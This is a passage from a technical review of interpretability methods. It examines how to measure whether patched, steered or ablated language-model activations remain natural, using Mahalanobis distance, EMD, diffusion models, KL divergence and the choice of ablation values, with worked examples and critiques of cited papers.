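$$d_{\text{LLR}} = \min_{w} \Big\| \tilde h - \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j x_j \Big\|, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Grant and colleagues call this sum a convex combination, but their formula allows negative weights. With weights of 11 and −10, the weighted sum of two neighbours lies beyond them by ten times the distance between them, so this measure also permits large movements in some directions. A small regularisation term in the fit only partly discourages such weights.

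Kernel density estimation places a small Gaussian bump on every natural activation and adds them up. In $d$ dimensions, with bandwidth $b$,

$$\hat p(\tilde h) = \frac{1}{n\,(2\pi b^2)^{d/2}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\tilde h - x_i\|^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

A low density suggests an unusual state. The estimate can follow rings and separate clusters, but the same bandwidth has to suit every direction.

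### Two edits of equal length

Suppose natural activations follow a two-dimensional Gaussian centered at the origin, with variances of 100 and 1. The base state is (10, 0), one standard deviation from the mean along the long axis. The table compares two edits of length 5 and a mean ablation.

| Edit | Edited state | Norm ratio | Cosine | Mahalanobis distance | Natural states farther out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
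| Add (5, 0) | (15, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Add (0, 5) | (10, 5) | 1.12 | 0.89 | 5.1 | About 2 in a million |
| Replace with the mean | (0, 0) | 0 | Undefined | 0 | All |

Adding (5, 0) is the larger disturbance by norm ratio, but by Mahalanobis distance it produces an ordinary state, while adding (0, 5) produces one that the model would almost never reach. The cosine agrees with the Mahalanobis distance here only because the unusual direction happens to be perpendicular to the base state. If the base state were (0, 1), adding (0, 5) would leave the cosine at 1 and produce a state six standard deviations from the mean.

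Kernel density estimation depends on the bandwidth. With many samples and a bandwidth of 5, the estimate is close to a Gaussian with variances of 125 and 26, and it assigns almost the same density to (15, 0) and (10, 5) because the kernels are too wide for the short axis. Local linear reconstruction cannot tell the two edits apart if it uses three neighbours that do not lie on a line, since their weighted sums cover the whole plane.

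### Measures for whole sets

The earth mover's distance (EMD) compares a set of edited states with a set of natural ones. If each set has $N$ members, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the total moved from natural state $x_i$ to edited state $\tilde h_j$, then

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, \|x_i - \tilde h_j\|$$

Each state must send or receive exactly $1/N$ of the total. The result is the smallest average distance needed to turn one set into the other.

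The EMD can be zero even when the edited states don't fit the runs they are placed in. Suppose half the sentences in a sample are singular and half are plural, with values of −1 and +1 on the invented number coordinate. Swapping the singular and plural values leaves the overall set of values unchanged, so the EMD is 0. Changing only the singular sentences to +1 gives an EMD of 1, although every edited value is natural. That second edit should be compared with natural states from plural sentences only.

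The average also doesn't show how the divergence is distributed across states. On a single coordinate, shifting all 100 states up by 0.5 gives the same EMD as shifting only the highest one up by 50. To count how many edited states are unusual, a researcher needs to measure each one separately and compare it with natural states on the same measure.

### Distances in thousands of dimensions

In the two-dimensional example, a Mahalanobis distance of 5 is extreme. In 4,096 dimensions it is also extreme, but for the opposite reason. For a Gaussian, $D^2$ is a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables, so a typical state has

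$$D \approx \sqrt d = \sqrt{4096} = 64$$

with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. About 95 per cent of natural states lie between 62.6 and 65.4, and practically none lie anywhere near 5. A similar pattern appears in real text embeddings, vectors that summarise whole texts. *Trust The Typical* (2026), a method for detecting unsafe prompts, found that their distances closely followed the distribution expected for 1,024 independent normal variables, which has a typical value of 32. Residual streams may fit the Gaussian less well.

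The default cut-off of 2 in *reward-lens* does not adjust for the number of dimensions. The paper describes the cut-off as being "in σ units", but gives the ordinary Mahalanobis formula, without dividing by $\sqrt d$ or standardising the result. A cut-off of 2 suits one dimension, where about 5 per cent of natural values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. In ten dimensions, it flags about 95 per cent of natural Gaussian states. The paper's two reward models have 4,096 dimensions, so it would flag practically all natural states.

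When the library flags every patched state, its "pernicious" label depends only on the size of a patch's effect. The library also computes a reliability score, one minus the share of components with pernicious patches, and warns when the score falls below 0.7. In a model with 64 components, pernicious patches in 20 of them trigger the warning, even if every patched state is natural. The paper reports no experiments with this check.

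Dividing by $\sqrt d$ would bring a typical state to about 1, but the distance could still miss a large edit along a single direction. Suppose a natural state has $D = 64$, and an edit moves it $m$ standard deviations in a direction in which it was average. The new distance is $\sqrt{4096 + m^2}$, which passes the 95th percentile of natural distances only when $m$ exceeds about 12. An edit of ten standard deviations, far outside the natural range for that direction, therefore stays below this threshold because the distance also includes ordinary variation in thousands of other directions. In ten dimensions, a move of about three standard deviations would pass the 95th percentile.

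A third problem is that mean ablation replaces a state with the mean, which gives $D = 0$ and passes any upper cut-off, although no natural state lies near the mean. With 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, natural states typically lie 64 from the mean and about 90 from one another. The mean is therefore closer to almost every natural state than those states are to each other, so it also passes a nearest-neighbour test. Kernel density estimation gives it a far higher density than a held-out natural state. Adding a lower cut-off on $D$ would catch the error.

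### Few samples and very large coordinates

A 4,096-dimensional covariance matrix has more than eight million distinct entries. An estimate from 1,000 activations has nonzero variance in at most 999 directions, so it has no inverse. The *reward-lens* experiments use roughly 695 preference pairs, or about 1,390 responses, which is still too few if each response supplies one activation per component. The library's published formula does not correct for this. The pseudo-inverse, a common substitute, ignores every direction in which the sample does not vary, so an edit that moves only in those directions adds nothing to the distance.

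More samples than dimensions make the inverse possible but not necessarily accurate. For Gaussian data, if $n$ activations supply the covariance estimate, a new natural state has an average squared distance of about

$$d\,\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}$$

With $d = 4096$ and $n = 8192$, the estimated squared distance of a new natural state averages twice the true value, so new natural states appear at a distance of about 90. The activations used for the estimate still appear at about 64. A researcher who took the baseline from those activations would classify nearly every new natural state as divergent.

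Several simplifications need fewer samples. Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, so that no direction has zero variance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), which looks for unusual inputs rather than edits, tests the Mahalanobis distance along only the top principal components and, for SAE features, a version that treats the features as independent. The independent version doesn't require estimating correlations, but it can't detect broken correlations, such as the mismatch between $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the cancelling-weights network.

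Keeping only the top components has a related drawback. A dormant direction has no natural variance, so it is among the first that principal component analysis (PCA) discards. The local PCA residual covers the discarded directions, since it measures only movement outside the retained ones. An edit could pass either test and fail the other, which is a reason to run both.

Very large activations in a few coordinates distort simpler measures such as cosine similarity and the norm ratio. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes hidden states in which some coordinates are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and often dominate the norm. For example, if a 4,096-dimensional state has one coordinate fixed at 1,000 and the others vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, setting those others to 0 erases everything that distinguishes this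 state from others. Yet the cosine similarity and norm ratio between the original and edited states are both about 0.998. Subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its natural standard deviation removes this effect.

### Calibrating with held-out natural states

Researchers can address these problems by computing the same score for natural activations that were not used to fit the measure, then reporting where the edited state falls among them. This replaces a theoretical cut-off with an observed percentile and accounts for dimension, sample size and departures from a Gaussian. Unusually low scores matter as well as high ones, because a state can be unnaturally close to the mean. If a set of edited states were all natural, about 5 per cent would still score above the natural 95th percentile, so testing one edit in each of 64 components would produce about three flags.

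*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) calibrates norm ratios and cosines in this way for steering, patching and noise in Google's Gemma 3. Across 3,000 trials, 90 per cent of natural pairs at the same positions had norm ratios between 0.90 and 1.11 and cosines between 0.997 and 1.000. For the edited states, the paper reports norm ratios of 0.91 to 1.10 and cosines above 0.99, and describes both as well within the natural range. That is true of the norm ratios, but the cosines may fall below the range, since a value such as 0.992 is above 0.99 but less than 0.997.

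The band shows that these measures can exclude little here. If natural states from different trials usually have cosines above 0.997, replacing one trial's entire state with another's would usually pass. A large component shared by all the states, like the dominant coordinate in the earlier example, could produce such high cosines. The paper's better evidence is that edits shifted the activations by similar amounts at different positions but had the causal effect at only one. This counts against general disruption as the explanation, but not against a hidden pathway at that position.

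Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use a percentile to choose the strength of an edit. They collect activations from prompts on which the model does or does not show a behaviour, and keep the leading principal components that explain 40 per cent of the variance. They then steer as strongly as possible while the Mahalanobis distance from the target group stays below its 95th percentile:

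$$\alpha = \max\{\, a : D_+(\mathrm{PCA}(h_b + a v)) \le d_{0.95} \,\}$$

$D_+$ is the distance from activations that show the behaviour. The method reduces the dimension because, in high-dimensional spaces, distances become less informative and density estimates need too many samples. In tests on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, retaining 30 to 42 per cent of the variance gave the best and most stable steering.

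The method does not guarantee a natural state. The constraint does not cover the components that contain the other 60 per cent of the variance. Also, if no strength brings the state within the threshold, the formula gives the strength that comes closest, which still leaves the state outside. In all six models, the method changed behaviour in open-ended generation more on average than steering at a fixed strength of 1, but the fixed strength produced text with lower average perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned the text higher probability.

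The reference activations also have to come from the same layer, token position and kind of context as the edited state. Vogels and colleagues fit their distributions at the last token of a prompt, then apply the limit at every position they steer. They avoid fitting on answer tokens because these may be distributed differently from prompt tokens, but for the same reason, a limit fitted on prompt tokens may not suit steering during an answer. In a subject-verb agreement experiment, restricting the reference set to sentences with the intended subject number and similar wording gives a stricter test but leaves fewer activations to fit.

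Comparisons between sets of states need equally careful baselines. If states have 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, two separate natural samples of a few thousand states have an earth mover's distance (EMD) close to 90, because individual states lie so far apart. Adding a vector of length 10 to every state in one sample gives an EMD of at most 10 from the original sample. Edited states would therefore appear more natural than real ones if the baseline compared separate samples but the edited states were compared with their own originals.

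### Divergence under three common methods

Grant and colleagues compared edited activations with natural ones for mean-difference patching, SAE reconstruction and Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. Mean-difference patching steers a model using the difference between two groups' average activations. Their version of this method follows Feng and Steinhardt's 2024 study of how language models track which attribute belongs to which entity.

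| Method | Model and layer | Sample | Matched natural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average over all layers | 100 contexts at 4 token positions | The entity or attribute that naturally occurs in the intended position |
| SAE reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 activations | The activation that the SAE reconstructed |
| Boundless DAS | A Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, at the layer used in the original study | 1,000 activations | A state with the values the swap should produce |

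The paper measures the earth mover's distance (EMD) between edited and natural activations across all dimensions. For the baseline, it replaces the edited activations with the matched natural states in the table to avoid a bias from sampling. The edited states had a larger EMD than the baseline under all three methods. The paper shows these results in bar charts without printed values, and also reports other measures, including the local PCA residual, reconstruction error and kernel density.

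The survey shows that divergence can occur in ordinary uses of these methods, including ones that change behaviour accurately. It does not report what share of states fall outside the natural range, and it has results from only one layer for two of the methods. Grant and colleagues say the finding does not invalidate the methods. The SAE test edits no feature, so its divergence comes entirely from imperfect reconstruction. In feature experiments, researchers can avoid this source of divergence by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit.

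Their plots show the activations along the first two principal components, which can make a divergence look larger or smaller than it is in the full space. For mean-difference patching, they plotted layer 10 because it had the lowest EMD, but they noted that EMD did not necessarily match how divergent the plots looked. The EMD values would also be hard to compare with other work because the printed formula uses plain distance, while the reported software setting, an exponent of 2 in the GeomLoss package, uses half the squared distance.

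The reported EMD values come from a synthetic task with ten classes and two relevant coordinates. DAS trained only for correct behaviour produced an EMD of 0.032 along those coordinates, with an IIA of 0.997. Training on the counterfactual latent loss alone reduced the EMD to 0.007, with an IIA of 0.9988. Both alignments have nearly perfect accuracy, so IIA did not reveal that the first had more than four times the EMD of the second.

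Results on the same task offer some evidence that distance predicts failure on new classes. Across 30 trained alignments, Grant and colleagues found that an increase of 0.1 in EMD was associated with a fall of about 3.4 percentage points in IIA on new classes, and EMD accounted for 73 per cent of the variation. But the alignments came from only three training methods, each repeated across two data splits and five random seeds, so some other difference between the methods could have produced much of the relationship. The network was also far smaller than a language model.

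### Generative models of activations

A more flexible approach is to train a second network on the activations themselves, with no assumption that they form an ellipsoid or a flat surface. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion residual-stream activations from web text. Each model works at the middle layer of a Llama model with about 1 or 8 billion parameters. During training, they mix a natural activation $z_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

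$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

and the network learns to predict $\varepsilon - z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. Following that direction backwards in small steps turns pure noise into a new activation.

To check the generated activations, they used the Fréchet distance, another measure for whole sets. It compares only means and covariances:

$$\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

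| Compared with natural activations | 1-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Other natural activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generated activations, largest diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The first row is the natural baseline, the distance expected from finite sampling alone. For the smaller Llama model, the generated activations come much closer to this baseline than the SAE reconstructions do. For the larger one, their distance is still more than twice the baseline and only modestly lower than that of the SAE reconstructions. Luo and colleagues call the samples nearly indistinguishable from real activations, but their plots of the first two principal components support that description better than these distances do. Even matching means and covariances would not be enough, since *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting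 Basins* (2026) finds that later layers respond differently to Gaussian imitations of activations than to natural ones.

The same network can move an edited state back towards the natural set. Luo and colleagues mix the edited state with an equal weight of noise, then remove the noise in 20 steps. When they did this to unedited activations in the 8-billion-parameter model and ran the rest of the model on the result, its loss rose by 0.0513, compared with 0.1976 for SAE reconstructions. The comparison somewhat favours the diffusion model, because it starts from a half-noised activation that still contains much of the original, whereas the SAE has to rebuild the activation from a small number of active features.

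The steering tests covered 500 SAE directions, three personality traits and positive sentiment. Language models judged the text. The correction made the text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept, and it helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation. These results suggest that some of the damage from strong steering comes from leaving the natural distribution, and that returning activations to it can preserve some of the intended effect.

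The correction makes claims about mechanism harder to test. The noise removes part of the base run's information, and the diffusion model replaces it without access to the original activation or the rest of the run. The result may be a natural state that differs from the base in more than the intended variable. If the effect disappears after correction, the researcher cannot tell whether it depended on the unnatural part of the edit or whether the correction also removed the intended change. Luo and colleagues list as limitations that their model handles single tokens and has no access to the clean activation. The model can therefore support marginal naturalness at best. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a related model on activations paired with text conditions, layers and token positions, which gives it more information about what the state should represent.

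*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* trains a model to map activations from verbose reasoning to the distribution of activations from concise reasoning. The paper reports that very large coordinates in the activations prevent the model from learning useful structure and push steered states towards infinity. Luo and colleagues standardise every coordinate before adding noise.

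A generative model might also provide a score for individual edits. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss could flag unusual activations, but leave this for future work. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* includes a density score from a normalising flow, a generative model that can compute the probability density of any activation. High density is an unreliable sign of a natural state, however. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews studies in which generative models' likelihoods failed to identify unfamiliar data, and describes an alternative called typicality. The test compares a state's negative log-density with its average over natural states, which is the entropy of the distribution:

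$$\big|\, -\log p(\tilde h) - H(p) \,\big|$$

*LACToS* (2026) cites earlier studies in which typicality worked better than likelihood for recognising unfamiliar images, especially in high dimensions. For a Gaussian, the typicality score equals $|D^2 - d|/2$, where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean and $d$ is the number of dimensions, so it penalises states that are either too close to the mean or too far from it. In 4,096 dimensions, a mean-ablated activation scores 2,048, while a typical natural one scores about 30.

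## Changes in loss and entropy, and the choice of replacement value

Researchers can also check the model's output for signs of an unrealistic edit. If later layers receive states that never occurred in training, the model may get worse at predictions the edit was not supposed to change. Measuring this damage requires no sample of natural activations, but some common measures give a broken output a better score than a correct one.

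### Four measurements of the output

Let $p$ be the unedited model's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the edited model's. The loss on a text is the average of $-\log q(y)$, where $y$ is the token that actually comes next. The edit changes the loss by

$$\Delta L = \text{average of } \log p(y) - \log q(y)$$

To test for side effects, a researcher computes $\Delta L$ on text where the edit should not affect the model's predictions. For an edit to the subject's grammatical number, this could be text in which no verb is expected.

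Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

It is 0 when the model is certain of one token and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two sets of probabilities and is 0 only if they are identical:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The last measurement is the total probability of irrelevant tokens. In the agreement task, this is everything except "is" and "are".

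If the next token followed the model's own probabilities $p$, the expected rise in loss would equal the KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$. Real text doesn't follow them exactly, so the two can differ. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that lowers next-token loss when its reconstructions replace the original activations. But with 64 active directions, its KL from the base model is 495 on the paper's scale, compared with 109 for an ordinary TopK SAE. The paper attributes this to the reconstruction raising the probability of the correct token, which necessarily moves the output away from the base model's. That explains some increase in KL, but not its size. A researcher who wants to explain the base model has to explain its mistakes too, so an SAE that corrects them is a less faithful substitute.

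### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose the only possible tokens are "is", "are" and "of". The singular sentence gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the plural sentence gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. An edit meant to make the subject plural should therefore produce the second set. With natural logarithms, so that the results are in nats, the KL of this clean flip from the original output is

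$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.7} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.63$$

For an edit that breaks the model and leaves all three tokens equally likely, it is $\ln 3 - H(p) = 1.10 - 0.80 = 0.30$. The table adds a third edit, which makes the model confident in an irrelevant token, and also gives the normalised patching effect $\rho$, calculated from the logits of "are" and "is".

| Output | Probabilities | Entropy | KL from original | KL from natural plural output | Probability of "of" | ρ |
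|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Clean flip | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Confident in "of" | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 0.82 | 0.7 | 0.78 |

The clean flip scores more than twice as high as the broken output on KL from the original, because this measure counts the intended change as disturbance. Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the formula still gives the clean flip the higher value, 0.63 against 0.32. Entropy and KL from the natural plural output both correctly rank the broken output as more disturbed.

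The patching effect can also mislead. A uniform output has $\rho = 0.5$, so an edit that erased all information about the verb would appear to have transferred half the effect of the subject's grammatical number. The output that is confident in "of" scores even higher, at 0.78. Its entropy is also normal, and only the last token's probability and the two KL columns show a problem.

KL from the original output is still the right measure when an edit should change nothing, as with SAE reconstructions, the ablation of a component that supposedly plays no part in a task, and text unrelated to the edit. When an edit should change the output, the comparison has to be with a matched natural state, which a later section explains how to obtain. This comparison also prevents misreadings of entropy. For example, "The sheep near the senators" can take a singular or plural verb, so an edit that makes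 the subject's grammatical number ambiguous should raise the entropy.

### Failures that the output does not show

All four measurements can be normal even when the edit works through a hidden pathway. In the ReLU network from Grant and colleagues, B1 + δ has the same score as the natural state A2, but that score comes entirely from the hidden unit. Probabilities calculated from the score are the same for both states, so their entropy and loss are also the same, and the KL divergence between them is 0.

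Averages can also hide rare failures. An edit that adds 5 nats to the loss on one token in 10,000 raises the average by only 0.0005 nats. A dormant behavioural change is likely to show this pattern, so the highest percentiles of the loss change are worth reporting along with the mean. The average change after an ablation may also be small because later components sometimes take over the missing function.

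### How each replacement value departs from natural states

An ablation is supposed to show what happens without a component's information. But the later layers still need some input, and any replacement conveys some information. Suppose a component writes two coordinates. The first is the subject's grammatical number, −1 or +1 equally often, and the second has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.

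| Replacement | New value | Departure from natural states |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | The number is never 0, and the second coordinate is 5 standard deviations below its mean |
| Mean | (0, 5) | The number is never 0, but the second coordinate is ordinary |
| Original plus strong Gaussian noise | Random | Usually outside the natural range of at least one coordinate |
| Value from a random sentence | For example (1, 4.6) | None at this site, but the number conflicts with the rest of the run about half the time |
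| Optimal constant | Whatever value gives the lowest loss | Depends on the later layers |

Researchers have most often used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the natural vectors. Adding it multiplies the variance by ten, so the noised vectors lie about 3.2 times as far from the mean as natural ones.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* replaces activations with their values from other inputs. Redwood prefers this to zero and mean ablation partly because a constant can raise or lower performance for no meaningful reason. For example, if a model that predicts a number happens to give larger answers when one component is set to its mean, mean ablation will seem to help on data where the model guesses too low and to hurt where it guesses too high. A constant also removes all variation in the activation, so the test may miss later computation that depends on that variation.

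Causal scrubbing turns a hypothesis about a network into a list of swaps that should leave its behaviour unchanged. Suppose the hypothesis is that, in layer 13, only attention head 7 matters for agreement, and only through the subject's number. For each test sentence, the researcher would:

1. Replace head 7's output with its output on another sentence whose subject has the same number.
2. Replace the outputs of the layer's other heads with their outputs on a sentence picked at random.
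3. Run the remaining layers and record the loss.

The score compares the average loss with that of the unedited model:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the model's outputs are paired with the wrong labels. If the loss is 4.0 with shuffled labels, 1.3 after scrubbing and 1.0 for the unedited model, the hypothesis recovers 90 per cent of the difference between the shuffled and unedited losses. Because the score uses average loss, errors that raise the loss on some sentences can cancel errors that lower it on others.

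Each copied value is natural at its own site, but the combination may not be. The researcher must choose whether to take all the supposedly irrelevant values from one sentence or from several. Taking them from several sentences allows more swaps and so tests a more specific hypothesis, but it also breaks more of the natural correlations between values. A low score can therefore mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or that the mixture disrupted the later layers.

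### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or give it conflicting information that it never met in training. They want to measure deletion alone, so they choose the constant that does the least harm:

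$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(q_{x,a},\, p_x)\big]$$

Here $p_x$ is the model's output on input $x$, $q_{x,a}$ is its output after the constant $a$ replaces the component's value, and $\ell$ measures the difference between them, for example by KL divergence. In practice, $a$ starts at the component's mean and is then improved by gradient descent.

No replacement that is independent of the input has a lower expected loss than the best constant. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses from constant replacements, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Li and Janson infer that any loss above this minimum comes from spoofing.

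A small example shows the difference. Suppose a component carries only the subject's number, and the model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.9 and the wrong verb 0.1. A number of 0, which never occurs naturally, makes the verbs equally likely. Using 0 for every sentence gives a KL from the original output of

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.37$$

When the replacement values come from random sentences, half have the right number and leave the loss unchanged. The others flip the verb and raise the loss by $0.8 \ln 9 = 1.76$, so the average increase is 0.88. The optimal constant is 0, and resampling raises the loss by 0.51 more than this constant does, an excess due to spoofing. But resampling always inserts a natural value, while the component never produces 0, so the replacement with the lower loss is the less natural one here.

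Li and Janson tested the methods on indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, the optimal constant raised the loss 11 per cent as much as zero ablation did, 18 per cent as much as resampling did and 33 per cent as much as the mean did. They compared each method's ranking of components with that from counterfactual patching, which takes values from the same sentence with different names.

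| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.907 |

The choice of replacement value also affects the search for circuits, the small sets of components and connections that suffice for a task. When all but 1,000 connections were ablated, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had 32 per cent lower loss than under counterfactual patching, 62 per cent lower than under mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than under resampling. Under the other three methods, automatic search found circuits that were smaller than the IOI circuit earlier researchers had found by hand and had 84 to 85 per cent lower loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the manual one had only 29 per cent lower loss. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made the manual circuit look worse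 than it was.

Another explanation is that the constants themselves help lower the loss. They carry no information about the individual sentence, but gradient descent fits them to IOI sentences, so together they could push later layers toward predicting a name. A circuit explanation that relies on hundreds of fitted vectors is also larger than its number of connections suggests. Since the objective contains no penalty for divergence, a constant might also keep the loss low by activating a hidden pathway. Optimal ablation gives a good estimate of how much the model's performance depends on a component's information, but a low loss is not evidence that the ablated state is natural.

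### Gaussian noise compared with token replacement

In activation patching, researchers often choose the replacement at the input. Meng and colleagues (2022) studied factual recall by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the network, of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored individual activations from the clean run to see which ones brought back the answer "Paris". The alternative, token replacement, swaps the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum".

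In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with token replacement. They restored groups of neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters) on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect of restoring the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, a result that had supported the view that the middle layers store facts. With token replacement, this peak was barely visible. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

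The difference alone doesn't show which result is right. Zhang and Nanda looked for evidence inside GPT-2 small on 500 IOI sentences, corrupting the second mention of the repeated name, such as the second "John" in "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Attention heads called Name Movers normally attend to the correct name, here "Mary", and copy it to the output.

| Measurement | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
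|---|---|---|
| Name Movers' attention in the corrupted run (clean run: 0.58 on the correct name) | Same pattern, with the names exchanged | 0.26 on the correct name, 0.21 on the repeated one |
| Logit difference recovered by restoring the S-Inhibition Heads (1 means full recovery) | 1.04 | 0.49 |

The S-Inhibition Heads in the second row direct the Name Movers away from the repeated name, so restoring their clean outputs should repair the Name Movers' behaviour. It did after token replacement, but after noise it recovered only about half of the logit difference.

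The attention result is the weaker of the two, because dividing attention between the names might be a normal response to missing information about which one appeared twice. Sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, Charlie gave a book to", where neither name repeats, would be a suitable control. The failed restoration is harder to explain this way, because the restored heads supply the missing information.

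Noise also reversed the apparent role of head 0.10, an early head that detects repeated names. The head helps on clean prompts but seemed to hurt performance under noise. It reads the noised embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, token replacement produced sharper peaks than noise did. The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the correct answer.

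Token replacement can make harmful heads hard to detect when the measure is the probability of the correct answer. In the IOI test, it reduced this probability to an average of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Zhang and Nanda's search missed head 11.10, a harmful head whose effect was −0.022. Noise left the probability at 0.13, so a harmful head could lower it by more. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever suitable pairs exist, with the logit difference as the measure.

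Li and Janson later replaced the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant instead of noise. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no group of attention layers recovered more than 20.2 per cent under noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0 per cent under noise and 1.7 per cent with the constant. Noise therefore made the effect look more spread out across the attention layers, although it had sharpened the peak in Zhang and Nanda's MLP tests. Researchers can't correct for an off-distribution corruption by assuming that it always biases results in the same direction.

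Recent work on finding circuits uses paired inputs as its reference. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study attribution patching, which estimates a patch's effect from the gradient of the output measure $m$:

$$m(h_s) - m(h_b) \approx \nabla m(h_b) \cdot (h_s - h_b)$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for every component, whereas actual patching needs a separate run for each. Zhang and Wang compare the estimates with actual patches between inputs that differ in a name or a random token. Adding a term for the curvature of the later layers reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. It also improved the recovery of attention heads on IOI and on Greater-Than, a task about completing a range of years.

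The reference is the patch's actual effect on the output, so an effect that runs through a hidden pathway would count as correct. Paired inputs also differ in quality. Swapping one name for another produces another ordinary sentence, but inserting a random token may produce text that the model rarely saw in training.

### SAE errors and random vectors of equal length

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction should change nothing, so KL from the original output is the natural measure. Wes Gurnee's post *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024) compared these replacements with edits that moved each activation the same distance in a random direction, using GPT-2 small and 2 million tokens of text. In the residual stream, the reconstructions raised KL 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random edits. A gap remained when Gurnee edited a single position, so errors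 accumulating across positions could not account for it.

One commenter suggested that SAE errors lie along directions that the model uses, as they would if an SAE found the right directions but got their coefficients slightly wrong. Later layers are sensitive to changes along these directions, whereas a random vector mostly points in directions that matter little. The commenter was not confident in this account, because a real SAE learns its directions and coefficients together and can get both wrong.

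Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replicated the gap and then changed the random edits. Gurnee's random vectors were isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction, whereas natural activations vary far more in some directions than in others. An earlier attempt at a fairer comparison had moved each activation towards another one. This also subtracts part of the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that such edits change the output more than comparable ones without the subtraction. They therefore used the difference between two unrelated activations:

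$$\tilde h = x + \epsilon\,\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\|x_1 - x_2\|}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the length of the SAE's error, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are either real activations or samples from a Gaussian with the natural mean and covariance. These edits generally gave a KL much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions. The two were nearly the same at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) summarises the follow-up work as showing that the effect disappears, which is a stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim make.

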